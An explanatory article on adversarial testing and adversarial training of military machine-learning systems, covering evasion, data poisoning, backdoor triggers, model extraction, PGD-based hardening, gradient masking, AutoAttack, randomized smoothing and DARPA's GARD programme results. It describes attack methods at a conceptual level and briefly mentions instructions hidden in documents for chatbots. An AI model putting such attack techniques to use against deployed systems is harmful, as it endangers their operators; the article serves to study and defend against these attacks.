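# Adversarial training and adversarial testing of military autonomous systems and cyber defences

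## What adversarial testing and adversarial training are

Adversarial testing means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. The tester acts as an opponent would and searches for conditions that defeat the system, instead of sampling the ordinary conditions of its use. This practice has roots in war games and is much older than adversarial training, which belongs to machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn their behaviour from examples. In adversarial training, developers generate attacks against a model, pair them with the right answers and train the model on them so that it learns to withstand attacks of that kind.

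Armed forces have good reason to care about adversarial testing and adversarial training, because enemies will try to defeat their image recognisers, drones, network defence programs and aircraft controllers. People try to hide from a military image recogniser, for example, whereas one on a shopping site mostly has to handle careless photos. Someone has to decide whether each military system is fit for use against an enemy, using evidence gathered before the enemy has responded to it.

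### Learned models and written code

Programmers write software as explicit rules, line by line. If an attacker discovers that a program accepts messages longer than the memory set aside for them, an engineer can find the line that copies the message, add a length check and release the fix without changing the rest of the program.

A learned model has no such line. Its developers choose a general form, usually a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A training procedure then makes small changes to the weights, over many passes through labelled examples, until the model's answers are mostly right. An image recogniser may have millions of weights. No single weight stands for "lorry" or "tank", and most contribute to most answers.

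When a model mistakes a lorry for a tank, developers cannot correct just that error. Adjusting a few weights by hand to fix one picture would change the model's answers on other pictures, in ways nobody can predict from the weights. Developers can retrain with different data, but the new model may behave differently on any input. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) contrast this with ordinary security work, where a small code change often fixes the vulnerability. They write that a decade of research has made little headway against attacks on image classifiers. They also concede that conventional computing has flaws nobody can patch, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and flaws in the protocol that internet networks use to announce routes to each other. Defenders manage these by blocking known exploits and adding layers of protection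 around the weak part. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI, which means designing systems whose safety does not depend on the model being secure.

### A small change that adds up

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a learned model gets it wrong. The simplest case needs only multiplication.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. A score above zero means "vehicle", and one below zero means "no vehicle". In this example, each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may shift each value by at most 8/255. That is about 3 per cent of the full range, too little for a person to notice in any one pixel.

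The attacker lowers the values that have positive weights and raises those that have negative ones. Each shift then takes 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, off the score. That is nothing much, but there are 3,072 of them and they all pull the same way:

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

The picture's score for "vehicle" has now fallen from 0.9 to below zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule. With n inputs, weights of average size m and a limit ε on the change to each input, the score can move by up to ε × m × n. For the same limit on each pixel, the possible change in the score therefore grows with the number of pixels.

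Researchers dispute how far this explains the failures of deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and they showed that a change of 0.007 per value, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, could make a well-known network of the time mislabel a photograph. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, contrary to the linear explanation, a network's response was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The example is exact for linear models. For deep networks, it correctly shows many tiny changes working together but may give the wrong mechanism, though the attacks work whatever the mechanism is.

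A second dispute is about the size of the change. Tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, usually limit it to 8/255. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls this limit unrealistically strong, because simple detection software picked out the altered pictures almost perfectly, even though a person may see nothing odd in them. That result is less reassuring if attackers learn about the detector. An adaptive attack, designed against a specific defence after studying it, can aim to fool the classifier and the detector together, and one pair of researchers got past ten detection methods, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the catalogue of attacks and defences that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes.

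### Kinds of attack, and what a tester has to assume

The NIST catalogue sorts attacks on predictive systems, those that classify or forecast, into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. (For systems that generate text or images it has further entries, such as instructions that an attacker hides in a document for a chatbot to follow.)

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves a trained model unchanged and alters its input, as in the worked example. The alteration can be physical. Researchers have misled face recognition with a printed pair of spectacle frames and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Criminals use simpler methods. One team examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing anything. In a related attack on systems that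 act over time, such as those that play games or fly aircraft, the attacker can train an adversarial policy, a strategy for beating one particular learned agent by exploiting its mistakes.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data used to train or retrain a model, either to worsen its performance in general or to plant a particular error. In a backdoor attack, the model learns to misbehave only when a chosen pattern, called the trigger, is present. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case close to military concerns. Industrial plant operators often retrain their attack detectors on fresh operating data because the plant's normal signals drift. An attacker who feeds in false sensor readings during retraining can teach the detector to treat a later attack as normal.

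Model extraction is a privacy attack in which the attacker sends many queries to a model, records the answers and uses them to work out its design or build an imitation. Attackers often do this to prepare for evasion attacks, which they can develop on a good imitation. Such attacks tend to work on other models too. Goodfellow and colleagues found that attacks they built against one digit recogniser made another, trained differently, misclassify 40.9 per cent of the images.

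An adversarial test requires a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want wrong answers, a system too slow or unreliable to use, or secrets about the model and its data. Attacks range from white-box, made with full knowledge of the model, to black-box, made without access to its inner workings. NIST's list of what an attacker may be able to change includes the training data, the model's parameters, its source code and the inputs it receives in service; some attackers can only send queries. For a camera that looks for vehicles from the air, a threat model might say that the opponent wants one vehicle missed, has never seen the recogniser but can train a similar one, and can alter the vehicle's surface but not the camera. A result obtained under that threat model does not carry over to an opponent who has stolen the recogniser.

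How much a test should assume the attacker knows is contentious. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a US National Academies committee's study of testing for the Air Force, concludes that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems, because conventional security protects them. But it also acknowledges that an opponent can develop attacks on a more accessible model and then use them against the deployed one. Vassilev and colleagues add that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. White-box tests still seem worth running, as long as nobody treats the results as a forecast, because they give an idea of how much damage attacks could do if secrecy failed.

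### Random and adversarial testing

Most testing of learned models is random testing, in which the tester draws cases from the conditions expected in service, counts the failures and estimates how often the system will fail. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, the chance of seeing none in ten thousand trials is about 5 per cent, so a tester who sees none can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below roughly 3 in 10,000.

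The results of ordinary testing hold for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, but an opponent chooses a case deliberately. Adversarial testers therefore check whether an opponent could cause any failure within the limits of the threat model. A single such failure counts, however rarely it would occur without an opponent.

The linear classifier shows how different the answers to the two questions can be. If the tester shifts each of the 3,072 values by 8/255 as before, but chooses each direction by coin toss, most of the shifts cancel out. The score typically moves by ε × m × √n, or about 0.017, some 55 times less than the 0.96 that the attacker achieves with changes of the same size. To get even half the attacker's effect by luck, the tester would need a result nearly 28 standard deviations from the average, which will not happen in any number of trials that anyone could run. A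 long programme of random testing would therefore show, correctly, that this classifier is very stable under small random disturbances.

Experiments support this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary test images and 99 per cent of attacked ones. The permitted change was much larger than 8/255, though people could still read the digits easily. They also tried to harden a neural network by training it on randomly disturbed images. The original network misclassified 89.4 per cent of attacked images. Training with random noise gave an error rate of 86.2 or 90.4 per cent, depending on the kind of noise, while training on actual attacks reduced it to 17.9 per cent.

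A system that performs well against an opponent may still perform poorly in ordinary conditions. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared hardened image models with ordinary ones. The hardened models for CIFAR-10 classified between 27 and 64 per cent of pictures correctly under attack at the 8/255 limit, and between 82 and 94 per cent of undisturbed pictures. Adversarial training had substantially reduced their accuracy on undisturbed pictures compared with ordinary models of the same design. A buyer needs to test performance in both conditions and decide how much of one to give up for the other.

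An adversarial test that finds nothing is also weak evidence of robustness, because the testers may have been less inventive than the enemy. Only a proof avoids this problem. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit alters the model's output. For the linear classifier, this guarantee takes only simple arithmetic. A permitted change can move the score by at most 0.96, so every picture with a score further than 0.96 from zero is safe. Deep networks allow no such simple calculation, but Vassilev and colleagues describe two routes to a guarantee. One takes the model's most frequent answer over many noisy copies of the input, which works at scale but reduces accuracy and covers only some inputs. The other checks the network with the tools of formal logic, which is slow and hard to extend to large models. A guarantee covers only changes within the stated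 limit, so a proof about faint changes to every pixel does not cover a sticker.

### Attack, diagnosis, retraining, attack again

In practice, the two methods form a cycle. Testers agree on a threat model, then attack the system. When an attack succeeds, they try to find the cause, which may just as easily lie in the sensor, the training data or the software around the model as in the model itself. Developers then add the successful attacks, correctly labelled, to the training data and retrain the model, and the testers attack the new version. Adversarial training in the strict sense runs a small version of this cycle inside the training procedure, with new attacks against the current model at each step.

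Diagnosis is the difficult step. An engineer can usually trace a failure in ordinary software to its cause, but Sinha and colleagues observe that it is often hard to say why a learned model failed in a particular case. A team may have to settle for grouping failures by what they have in common, retraining the model on that group and hoping that it generalises.

People are tempted to skip the renewed attack on the retrained model, or to do it badly. Replaying the old attacks is not enough, because they exploited weights that retraining has since changed. Researchers have often published defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones; in one exercise, a single team defeated thirteen of them with attacks designed for each. The National Academies committee found that defences trained on known attacks are not effective against novel ones. It also warned that a model trained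 heavily on attacks may reveal to a patient opponent which attacks its makers had in mind.

The cycle has no natural end. Vassilev and colleagues think it can close off many lines of attack and so raise the effort a successful attack requires, possibly beyond what an opponent can manage. That is worth having, though it depends on the opponent's resources as much as on the system.

### From war games to AI red teams

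A red team is a group authorised to imitate an adversary to expose weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to the Prussian army of the early nineteenth century, whose officers trained on a tabletop war game with blue pieces for their own side and red ones for the enemy. Red later stood for the Soviet Union in the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US government. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red-team units, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. Red-teaming in this tradition is an exercise in critical thinking, and it can expose flaws in a plan before anything is built.

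Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began assigning teams to probe classified systems as an attacker would. By the 1990s organisations were hiring "tiger teams" for similar work. Over time cyber red teams acquired rules of engagement, shared catalogues of attackers' techniques and established procedures for disclosing what they found. AI red-teaming is more recent. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI outside the military and computer security had heard of red teams. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON held the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

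AI red-teaming has developed rather separately from the older practice of cyber red-teaming. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers mentioned a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but they reported none of the preparatory stages that are routine in cyber work, such as scanning a system for weak points. Sinha and colleagues want the two to merge because an attacker takes the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software around it. Others argue that AI differs enough from other software to need its own institutions, and that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-moving field. The case for merging looks stronger for weapons and vehicles, because their models are fielded as parts of larger systems. The National Academies committee also thought that conventional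 attacks on networks and software might well be a larger risk than the new attacks on models. This reasoning leads to operational AI red-teaming, in which a team attacks a complete system under field conditions.

### Developmental testing, operational testing and certification

Military systems are tested in stages, any of which can include an attack. Developmental testing, done while engineers are still building the system, checks whether the system and its parts meet their specifications. For a learned component, this includes measuring its performance on data that the developers held back from training. The National Academies committee wanted a well-resourced red team as early as this stage, to look for weaknesses introduced through open-source software or public data.

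Operational test and evaluation comes later and tests the military system under realistic conditions of use, with an opponent. The operators are ordinarily the kind of people who would use the system in service, not its designers. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, requires the department's director of operational testing to evaluate whether the weapons under that office's oversight have met standards for testing in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". Finally, certification is a decision, not a test, in which a responsible authority declares that the evidence shows that the system meets the requirements for its use.

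A backdoor can go undetected through all of this testing. The held-back data will not contain the trigger, the operational trials probably won't either, and the committee judged it intractable to test for every possible trigger. It proposed monitors that track the model's performance in service and act when it strays, and it wanted testers to simulate a backdoor attack to see whether the monitor detects it. Run-time assurance is a strict form of this idea for machines that move. A simple, verified monitor takes over when a learned controller is about to leave safe limits. The authority can then base part of its judgement on the monitor, which is small enough to check thoroughly.

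Learned systems are also difficult to certify because the evidence applies only to the version that was tested. A frozen model, whose parameters do not change after approval, remains that version in service, but a continuously adapting system, whose parameters change through learning on the job or frequent retraining, moves away from it. How much retesting each change should trigger is a question for aviation and defence rules. Freezing the model keeps the evidence valid but also preserves every weakness that an opponent may discover later, and fixing such a weakness requires retraining, which produces an untested model. Retraining on data from the field adds another risk, as the National Academies committee pointed out, because an opponent who can influence what the sensors record can steer the next version of the model to his advantage.

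## Training image recognisers against attack: the GARD programme

In February 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, invited proposals for a four-year programme on defending learned models against altered inputs and poisoned training data. The programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), focused mainly on image recognisers. The call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described growing pessimism in the field, as new attacks soon defeated each defence and attackers needed less and less knowledge of their targets. DARPA wanted a theory of why models are vulnerable to such attacks, defences against whole categories of attack, and a testbed for comparing those defences. It excluded research on countering any single attack.

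### What DARPA asked for

Every team that built defences had to work on still images and on sound or video. The tests would get harder over three phases, moving from one sensor to several and giving the attacker more resources and more knowledge of the model. At least one test in each phase had to involve a physical alteration, such as stickers on a street sign. An organisation that built defences could not also build the testbed, so no team would be evaluating its own defences.

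DARPA also set numerical goals for new defences, using two measures. The first is the share of the accuracy lost to an attack that a defence restores. If an attack lowers a recogniser's accuracy from 90 per cent to 10 and a new defence brings it back up to 50, the defence has restored 40 of the 80 points lost and scores 0.5. The second measure divides the points restored by the number an existing defence restores. If the existing one restores 20 points, the new one scores 2. For images, the goals were 0.3 and 1.3 in the first phase, 0.7 and 2 in the second, and 0.95 and 3 in the third. By the end, a defended recogniser was meant to lose only about a twentieth as much accuracy under attack as an undefended one.

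Two restrictions affect what anyone can conclude from the results. Military systems and data were out of scope because DARPA regarded GARD as basic research. Teams could also use only published attacks, although the testbed's builders could adapt these to each test. The ban on new attacks is awkward for a programme that tests defences, because the attack most likely to beat a new defence is one written after reading how the defence works.

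### Training against the worst case

DARPA's example of an existing defence was the method that Madry, Makelov and colleagues proposed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It is the standard form of adversarial training, and most hardened image models are based on it.

Ordinary training looks for weights, written θ, that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how far the model's answer on picture x is from the correct label y. Madry and colleagues replaced it with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

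min over θ of the average, over all (x, y), of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here δ is the attacker's change to the picture and ε is the limit on the change to each value. The attacker solves the inner problem by making the loss as large as possible, and the developer solves the outer one by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss small. The objective is attractive because it does not depend on any particular attack. If a model's true worst-case loss on a picture is low, no attack within the limit can do much harm, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

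Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network of useful size. Madry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this use climbs, despite the name. The procedure starts from a random point within the limit. It then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each of the picture's values would raise the loss. Each value moves one fixed step, α, in that direction, and any value that has left its permitted range returns to the edge of it (the "projection"):

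x ← project[ x + α × sign(gradient of L at x) ]

The procedure then calculates a new gradient at the new point and repeats. On the linear classifier in the earlier example, a single large step finds the best attack because the slope is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the slope changes from place to place, so the attack has to recalculate its direction at each step. After the last step, training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked picture, and the attack on the next batch uses the adjusted weights.

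Adversarial training takes far more computing than ordinary training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains with ten steps of 2/255 each within a limit of 8/255, a common setting. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computing as a whole update in ordinary training. Ten steps plus the update therefore take about eleven times as much computing, so a model that would ordinarily train in a day takes about eleven days.

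To test the approximation, Madry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on the same pictures and found that the losses it reached were nearly all alike. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This was not proof, but the conclusion has held up well. Their CIFAR-10 model got about 87 per cent of undisturbed pictures right and about 46 per cent of attacked ones at the 8/255 limit, where an undefended model gets almost none.

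Longer training can make a model worse at withstanding attacks on new pictures, even as it gets better at withstanding attacks on the pictures it has seen. Developers call this robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows this in a network whose accuracy on attacked test pictures jumped after the hundredth pass through the training data, when the developers reduced the size of the weight adjustments, and then fell as training went on.

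DARPA thought the method promising but slow. More seriously, DARPA noted, it protects only against the kinds of change the developer wrote into the objective, and an opponent can choose another kind.

### Defences that hid the slope

PGD relies on the slope of the loss, so a defence can stop it in two ways. It can correct the model's errors on slightly altered versions of each picture, or it can distort the slope so that the attack cannot find those errors. The second is much easier to do and often happens by accident, and the two look the same in a weak test.

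One kind of defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the model receives the picture. Most tiny changes vanish in the rounding, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no slope to follow. Pictures that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can search for them by keeping the rounding when running the model but leaving it out when calculating the slope. This gives a rough direction that is usually good enough. If the defence relies on randomness, the attacker averages the slope over many runs.

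In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested how common masked gradients were among nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. All nine were said to withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven depended on masked gradients, and the researchers' new attacks defeated six of these completely and the other partly. The remaining two both used adversarial training.

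A tester can look for signs of masked gradients. One is that a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, which shouldn't happen because extra knowledge should never hurt the attacker. Another is that the model keeps some of its accuracy even when the attacker may change the picture without limit.

By 2020 people who published defences knew these warnings, and many had tried adaptive attacks on their own work. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr and colleagues, describes the exercise mentioned earlier, in which one team still defeated thirteen such defences. The team worked mostly by reading each paper and its source code for reasons the defence might fail, then designed an attack around what they had found. They reported every defence they had selected at the outset, so the count of thirteen out of thirteen leaves out no failures. They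 accepted that some of the techniques might help a little, but said that anyone who claims this has to show it with a strong adaptive attack.

Testers can also check whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defence. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a test that slightly modifies a defended model so that a successful adversarial example is certain to exist, then runs the original evaluators' attack on it. An attack that fails to find such an example is too weak to show that the model has no other weaknesses. The test would have flagged the original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen defences. Buyers of a hardened recogniser could reasonably ask the supplier for the result of this test.

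### What AutoAttack standardised

Adaptive attacks take skilled people days or weeks, and the results depend on who does the work. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks intended as a minimum standard that anyone could run. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, so a careless or optimistic tester cannot pick bad ones. Another searches for the smallest change that produces an error. The last is a black-box attack that never uses the gradient, so gradient masking does not work against it. A picture counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under all four attacks.

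Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on more than fifty published models. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy under attack than originally reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened image models that uses AutoAttack, offers a small demonstration in which a model correctly classifies 46 of 50 unaltered pictures. The model gets 29 right (58 per cent) under an ordinary PGD attack and 27 (54 per cent) under the first component of AutoAttack. The difference between the two attacks is modest, but papers have claimed progress based on smaller differences.

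Designers can build defences that happen to resist the four attacks in AutoAttack, so RobustBench has a second column for the lowest accuracy that anyone has achieved with any attack. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds a filtering step to a model that has already had adversarial training. The filtered model scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, the highest figure on the CIFAR-10 list. An attack that worked round the filter when calculating the slope, as Athalye and colleagues had described, reduced this to 73.10 per cent. The same model scores 73.71 per cent without the filter. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, RobustBench records a fall from 44.78 to 42.25 per cent, again slightly below the unfiltered model. The filter seems to have made the models harder for AutoAttack to fool without making them more robust. Yet *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, still gives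 75.28 per cent as the accuracy of the most robust model.

### How far the scores have risen, and where they may stop

In April 2026 the top-ranked model on the CIFAR-10 list at the 8/255 limit dated from 2024. It classified 93.68 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and 73.71 per cent under attack. An attacker can therefore change the answer on about one in five of the pictures the model would otherwise get right, using changes most people would not notice. Accuracy under attack had improved greatly from 46 per cent in 2017, but this took seven years on a problem with only ten classes and thumbnail-sized pictures. The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 was about 43 per cent.

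Bartoldson and colleagues built the leading model for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), a study of how much further such progress could go. They trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of data, including artificial pictures from image generators, and fitted curves that predict accuracy under attack from model size, data and computing effort. The leading model used 300 million artificial pictures, 6,000 times the 50,000 in the original training set. The curves predict that accuracy under attack will keep rising slowly and then flatten out at about 90 per cent. Getting much beyond the current score by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computing.

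Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90 per cent too. Some of the altered pictures no longer looked like their original class. If an attack has turned a blurry frog into something most people would call a bird, a model that answers "bird" is hardly wrong. So part of the gap between 74 and 100 per cent comes from a fault in the test, which treats the original label as correct after any change of up to 8/255. The 90 per cent figure is rough, because the human experiment was small and the prediction extrapolates well beyond the data. Even so, a gap remains between the model's 74 per cent and people's estimated 90 per cent.

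Two years later, no other model has overtaken the study's own on that list. MeanSparse came closest, but it was the same model with a filter added. The 98 CIFAR-10 entries at this limit that *VanillaBench* analysed in 2026 include none from after 2024. This is consistent with the prediction of slow growth, but also with the simpler explanation that researchers lost interest in small pictures and moved on to language models. The two explanations cannot be distinguished from the ranking alone.

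### Guarantees from added noise

The main way to certify large networks is randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of a picture and treats the network as a black box. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyses the method.

The noise in each value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. When an attacker shifts the original picture slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds largely overlap. The votes can therefore change only so much. If a proportion p of the noisy copies receives the winning label, that label still wins for every picture within a distance

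R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average at which a bell curve has a proportion p of its area to the left.

With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 99 per cent of the copies in agreement, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the guaranteed radius R is 0.58. R is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, whereas the CIFAR-10 tests limit the change to each value to 8/255. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the picture a distance of about 1.74 (8/255 × √3072), three times the guaranteed radius. A distance of 0.58 spread evenly over the picture allows a change of only about 2.7/255 per value.

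More copies don't solve this, because the tester can only estimate p from a sample. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, a tester who wants 99.9 per cent confidence can claim only that p is above 0.99993, by the same arithmetic as for a random test with no failures. That limits R to 3.8σ, or 0.95 here. Adding more noise widens the radius but also obscures the picture. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of test pictures.

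The guarantee also covers only the stability of an answer, which may still be wrong. A sticker of five pixels by five that turns black to white covers only a fortieth of a thumbnail, but it moves the picture a distance of 8.7, far outside any radius above. The guarantee does not cover poisoned training data or a camera rotation of a few degrees. Classifying 100,000 copies of each picture would be too slow for a camera on a moving vehicle, which would have to use fewer copies and accept a smaller radius. For a military user, the method is most useful against faint digital changes to an image on its way to the recogniser, which is probably not the attack to worry about most.

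### Whether hardening must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the accuracy hardened models lose on undisturbed pictures can be an unavoidable loss, and constructed an example where it is. In their example, one strong clue points to the right class 95 per cent of the time, and a great many weak clues are each barely better than a coin toss. Combined, the weak clues indicate the right class almost every time, but each is so weak that a small change to the data can reverse all of them at once.

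A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not anyone attacks. To do better it has to use the weak clues, which makes it vulnerable to attack. If the strong clue is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most δ × p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 and ordinary accuracy of 99 per cent (δ = 0.01), the limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 19 per cent.

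The proof is sound, but it is about invented data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) examined whether real pictures resemble that data. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures of different classes differ by at least about 0.21 in at least one pixel value. Altering both pictures by up to 8/255 per value could close a gap of only 0.063. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on these pictures therefore exists, but it is difficult to find by training. This is compatible with the human ceiling near 90 per cent, because an altered picture of a frog can stop looking like a frog without coming close to any actual picture of a bird.

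If the loss of accuracy comes from training and not from the data, more data and better methods should reduce it, and to some extent they have. *VanillaBench* measured the loss by comparing 184 hardened models with ordinary models of the same or similar design. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 at the same limit, and 8.5 on ImageNet at half that limit. Only two of the 184 outperformed their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point. About half the comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Among the exact matches, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100.

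Strengthening the attack used in training can lower a model's accuracy on undisturbed pictures while barely improving its resistance to attack. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), raising the training attack's limit to around 10/255 partway through training lowered one method's accuracy on undisturbed pictures from 82.1 to 77.6 per cent and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.7 to 50.9 per cent. The paper's own method lost 3.4 percentage points on undisturbed pictures and gained a quarter of a point under AutoAttack.

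For a buyer, the value of hardening depends on how often attacks occur. Hardening makes the average CIFAR-10 model 7.6 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures and about 53 points more accurate on attacked ones. If every error matters equally, hardening is worthwhile only when an opponent has altered more than one picture in eight. For the current leader, compared with a typical ordinary model at 96 per cent accuracy, the threshold is about one in thirty. Errors do not matter equally, though, because an opponent alters the pictures he cares about, and missing a hidden missile launcher is worse than mislabelling a passing lorry. Still, a hardened recogniser makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures every day, and operators who find it unreliable in routine use may stop trusting it before an enemy tests it. The trade-off has not been proved unavoidable for real pictures, but anyone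 buying such a model today should assume they will face it.

### Tools delivered and robustness achieved

GARD's most visible products are tools for testing. Two Six Technologies, IBM, the research organisation MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research built them together, and DARPA (2021) released them to the public in December 2021. GARD's programme manager, Bruce Draper, compared the approach with cryptography, where codes have improved because designers let outsiders try to break them.

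Armory, the programme's testbed, runs a chosen attack on a chosen model under a stated threat model and records the result so that others can reproduce it. It draws many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that GARD improved. IBM started ART in 2018, as VentureBeat reports, and gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2020.

APRICOT is a set of more than 1,000 photographs for testing object detectors, models that find and name the objects in a scene. The photographs show printed adversarial patches, which MITRE captured at varying distances and angles and in varying light because earlier researchers had worked mostly on screens or in laboratories. Testers cannot redesign the printed patches to suit a new defence, so a later set uses photographs of green boards, onto which testers can project any patch, with matching light. Google contributed a set of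 deliberately broken defences so that evaluators can practise finding out why they fail.

The tools soon showed that undefended models were fragile. Armory's documentation describes a classifier of aerial scenes whose accuracy fell from 93 to 6 per cent when testers added the same faint pattern to every picture. Object detectors for overhead images also did badly. The table combines results from Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)*, which uses satellite pictures, and Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, which uses a simulated city. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones. The defence is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail and, ideally, the attacker's changes with it.

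| Test | No attack, no defence | Patch attack, no defence | Patch attack, compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures, patch of 50 × 50 pixels | 0.284 | 0.142 | 0.139 |
| Satellite pictures, patch of 100 × 100 pixels | 0.284 | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| Simulated city, colour camera | 0.65 | 0.05 | no result |
| Simulated city, colour and depth | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

In the third test, the detector missed 80 per cent of the real objects and reported 56 imaginary ones per picture. Compression hardly helped anywhere, and on satellite pictures without any attack it reduced the score from 0.284 to 0.232. The testers recorded "no result" where they could not run their strongest attack through the compression software, because the software masked the gradients the attack needed. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, where the attacker wants the detector to report a chosen object in place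 of the patch, the stronger attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time with or without compression.

These figures come from 20 simulated or 100 real pictures each, and compression was a baseline for GARD's teams to beat. They show how well the testbed exposes weaknesses. The robustness of the programme's own defences is harder to establish. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said in 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), but no measurements accompanied the claim.

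The CIFAR-10 ranking allows a rough comparison with the 2019 goals. An ordinary model classifies about 96 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but almost none under attack. The leading model gets 73.7 per cent right under attack, which recovers about 0.77 of the lost accuracy and would have met the second-phase goal of 0.7. The final goal of 0.95 would require 91 per cent, slightly more than Bartoldson and colleagues predict scaling can ever achieve, and slightly more than they think people manage. On the other measure, the leader does about 1.6 times as well as the defence of Madry and colleagues, short of the second-phase goal of 2. The final goal of 3 is impossible on CIFAR-10 because it would require an accuracy of well over 100 per cent. GARD's goals applied to other tests, including some where the older defence may barely work and a threefold gain is possible, so this comparison doesn't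 show that the programme failed. But on the problem researchers have studied longest, the best public model falls short of what DARPA hoped to have by about 2023.

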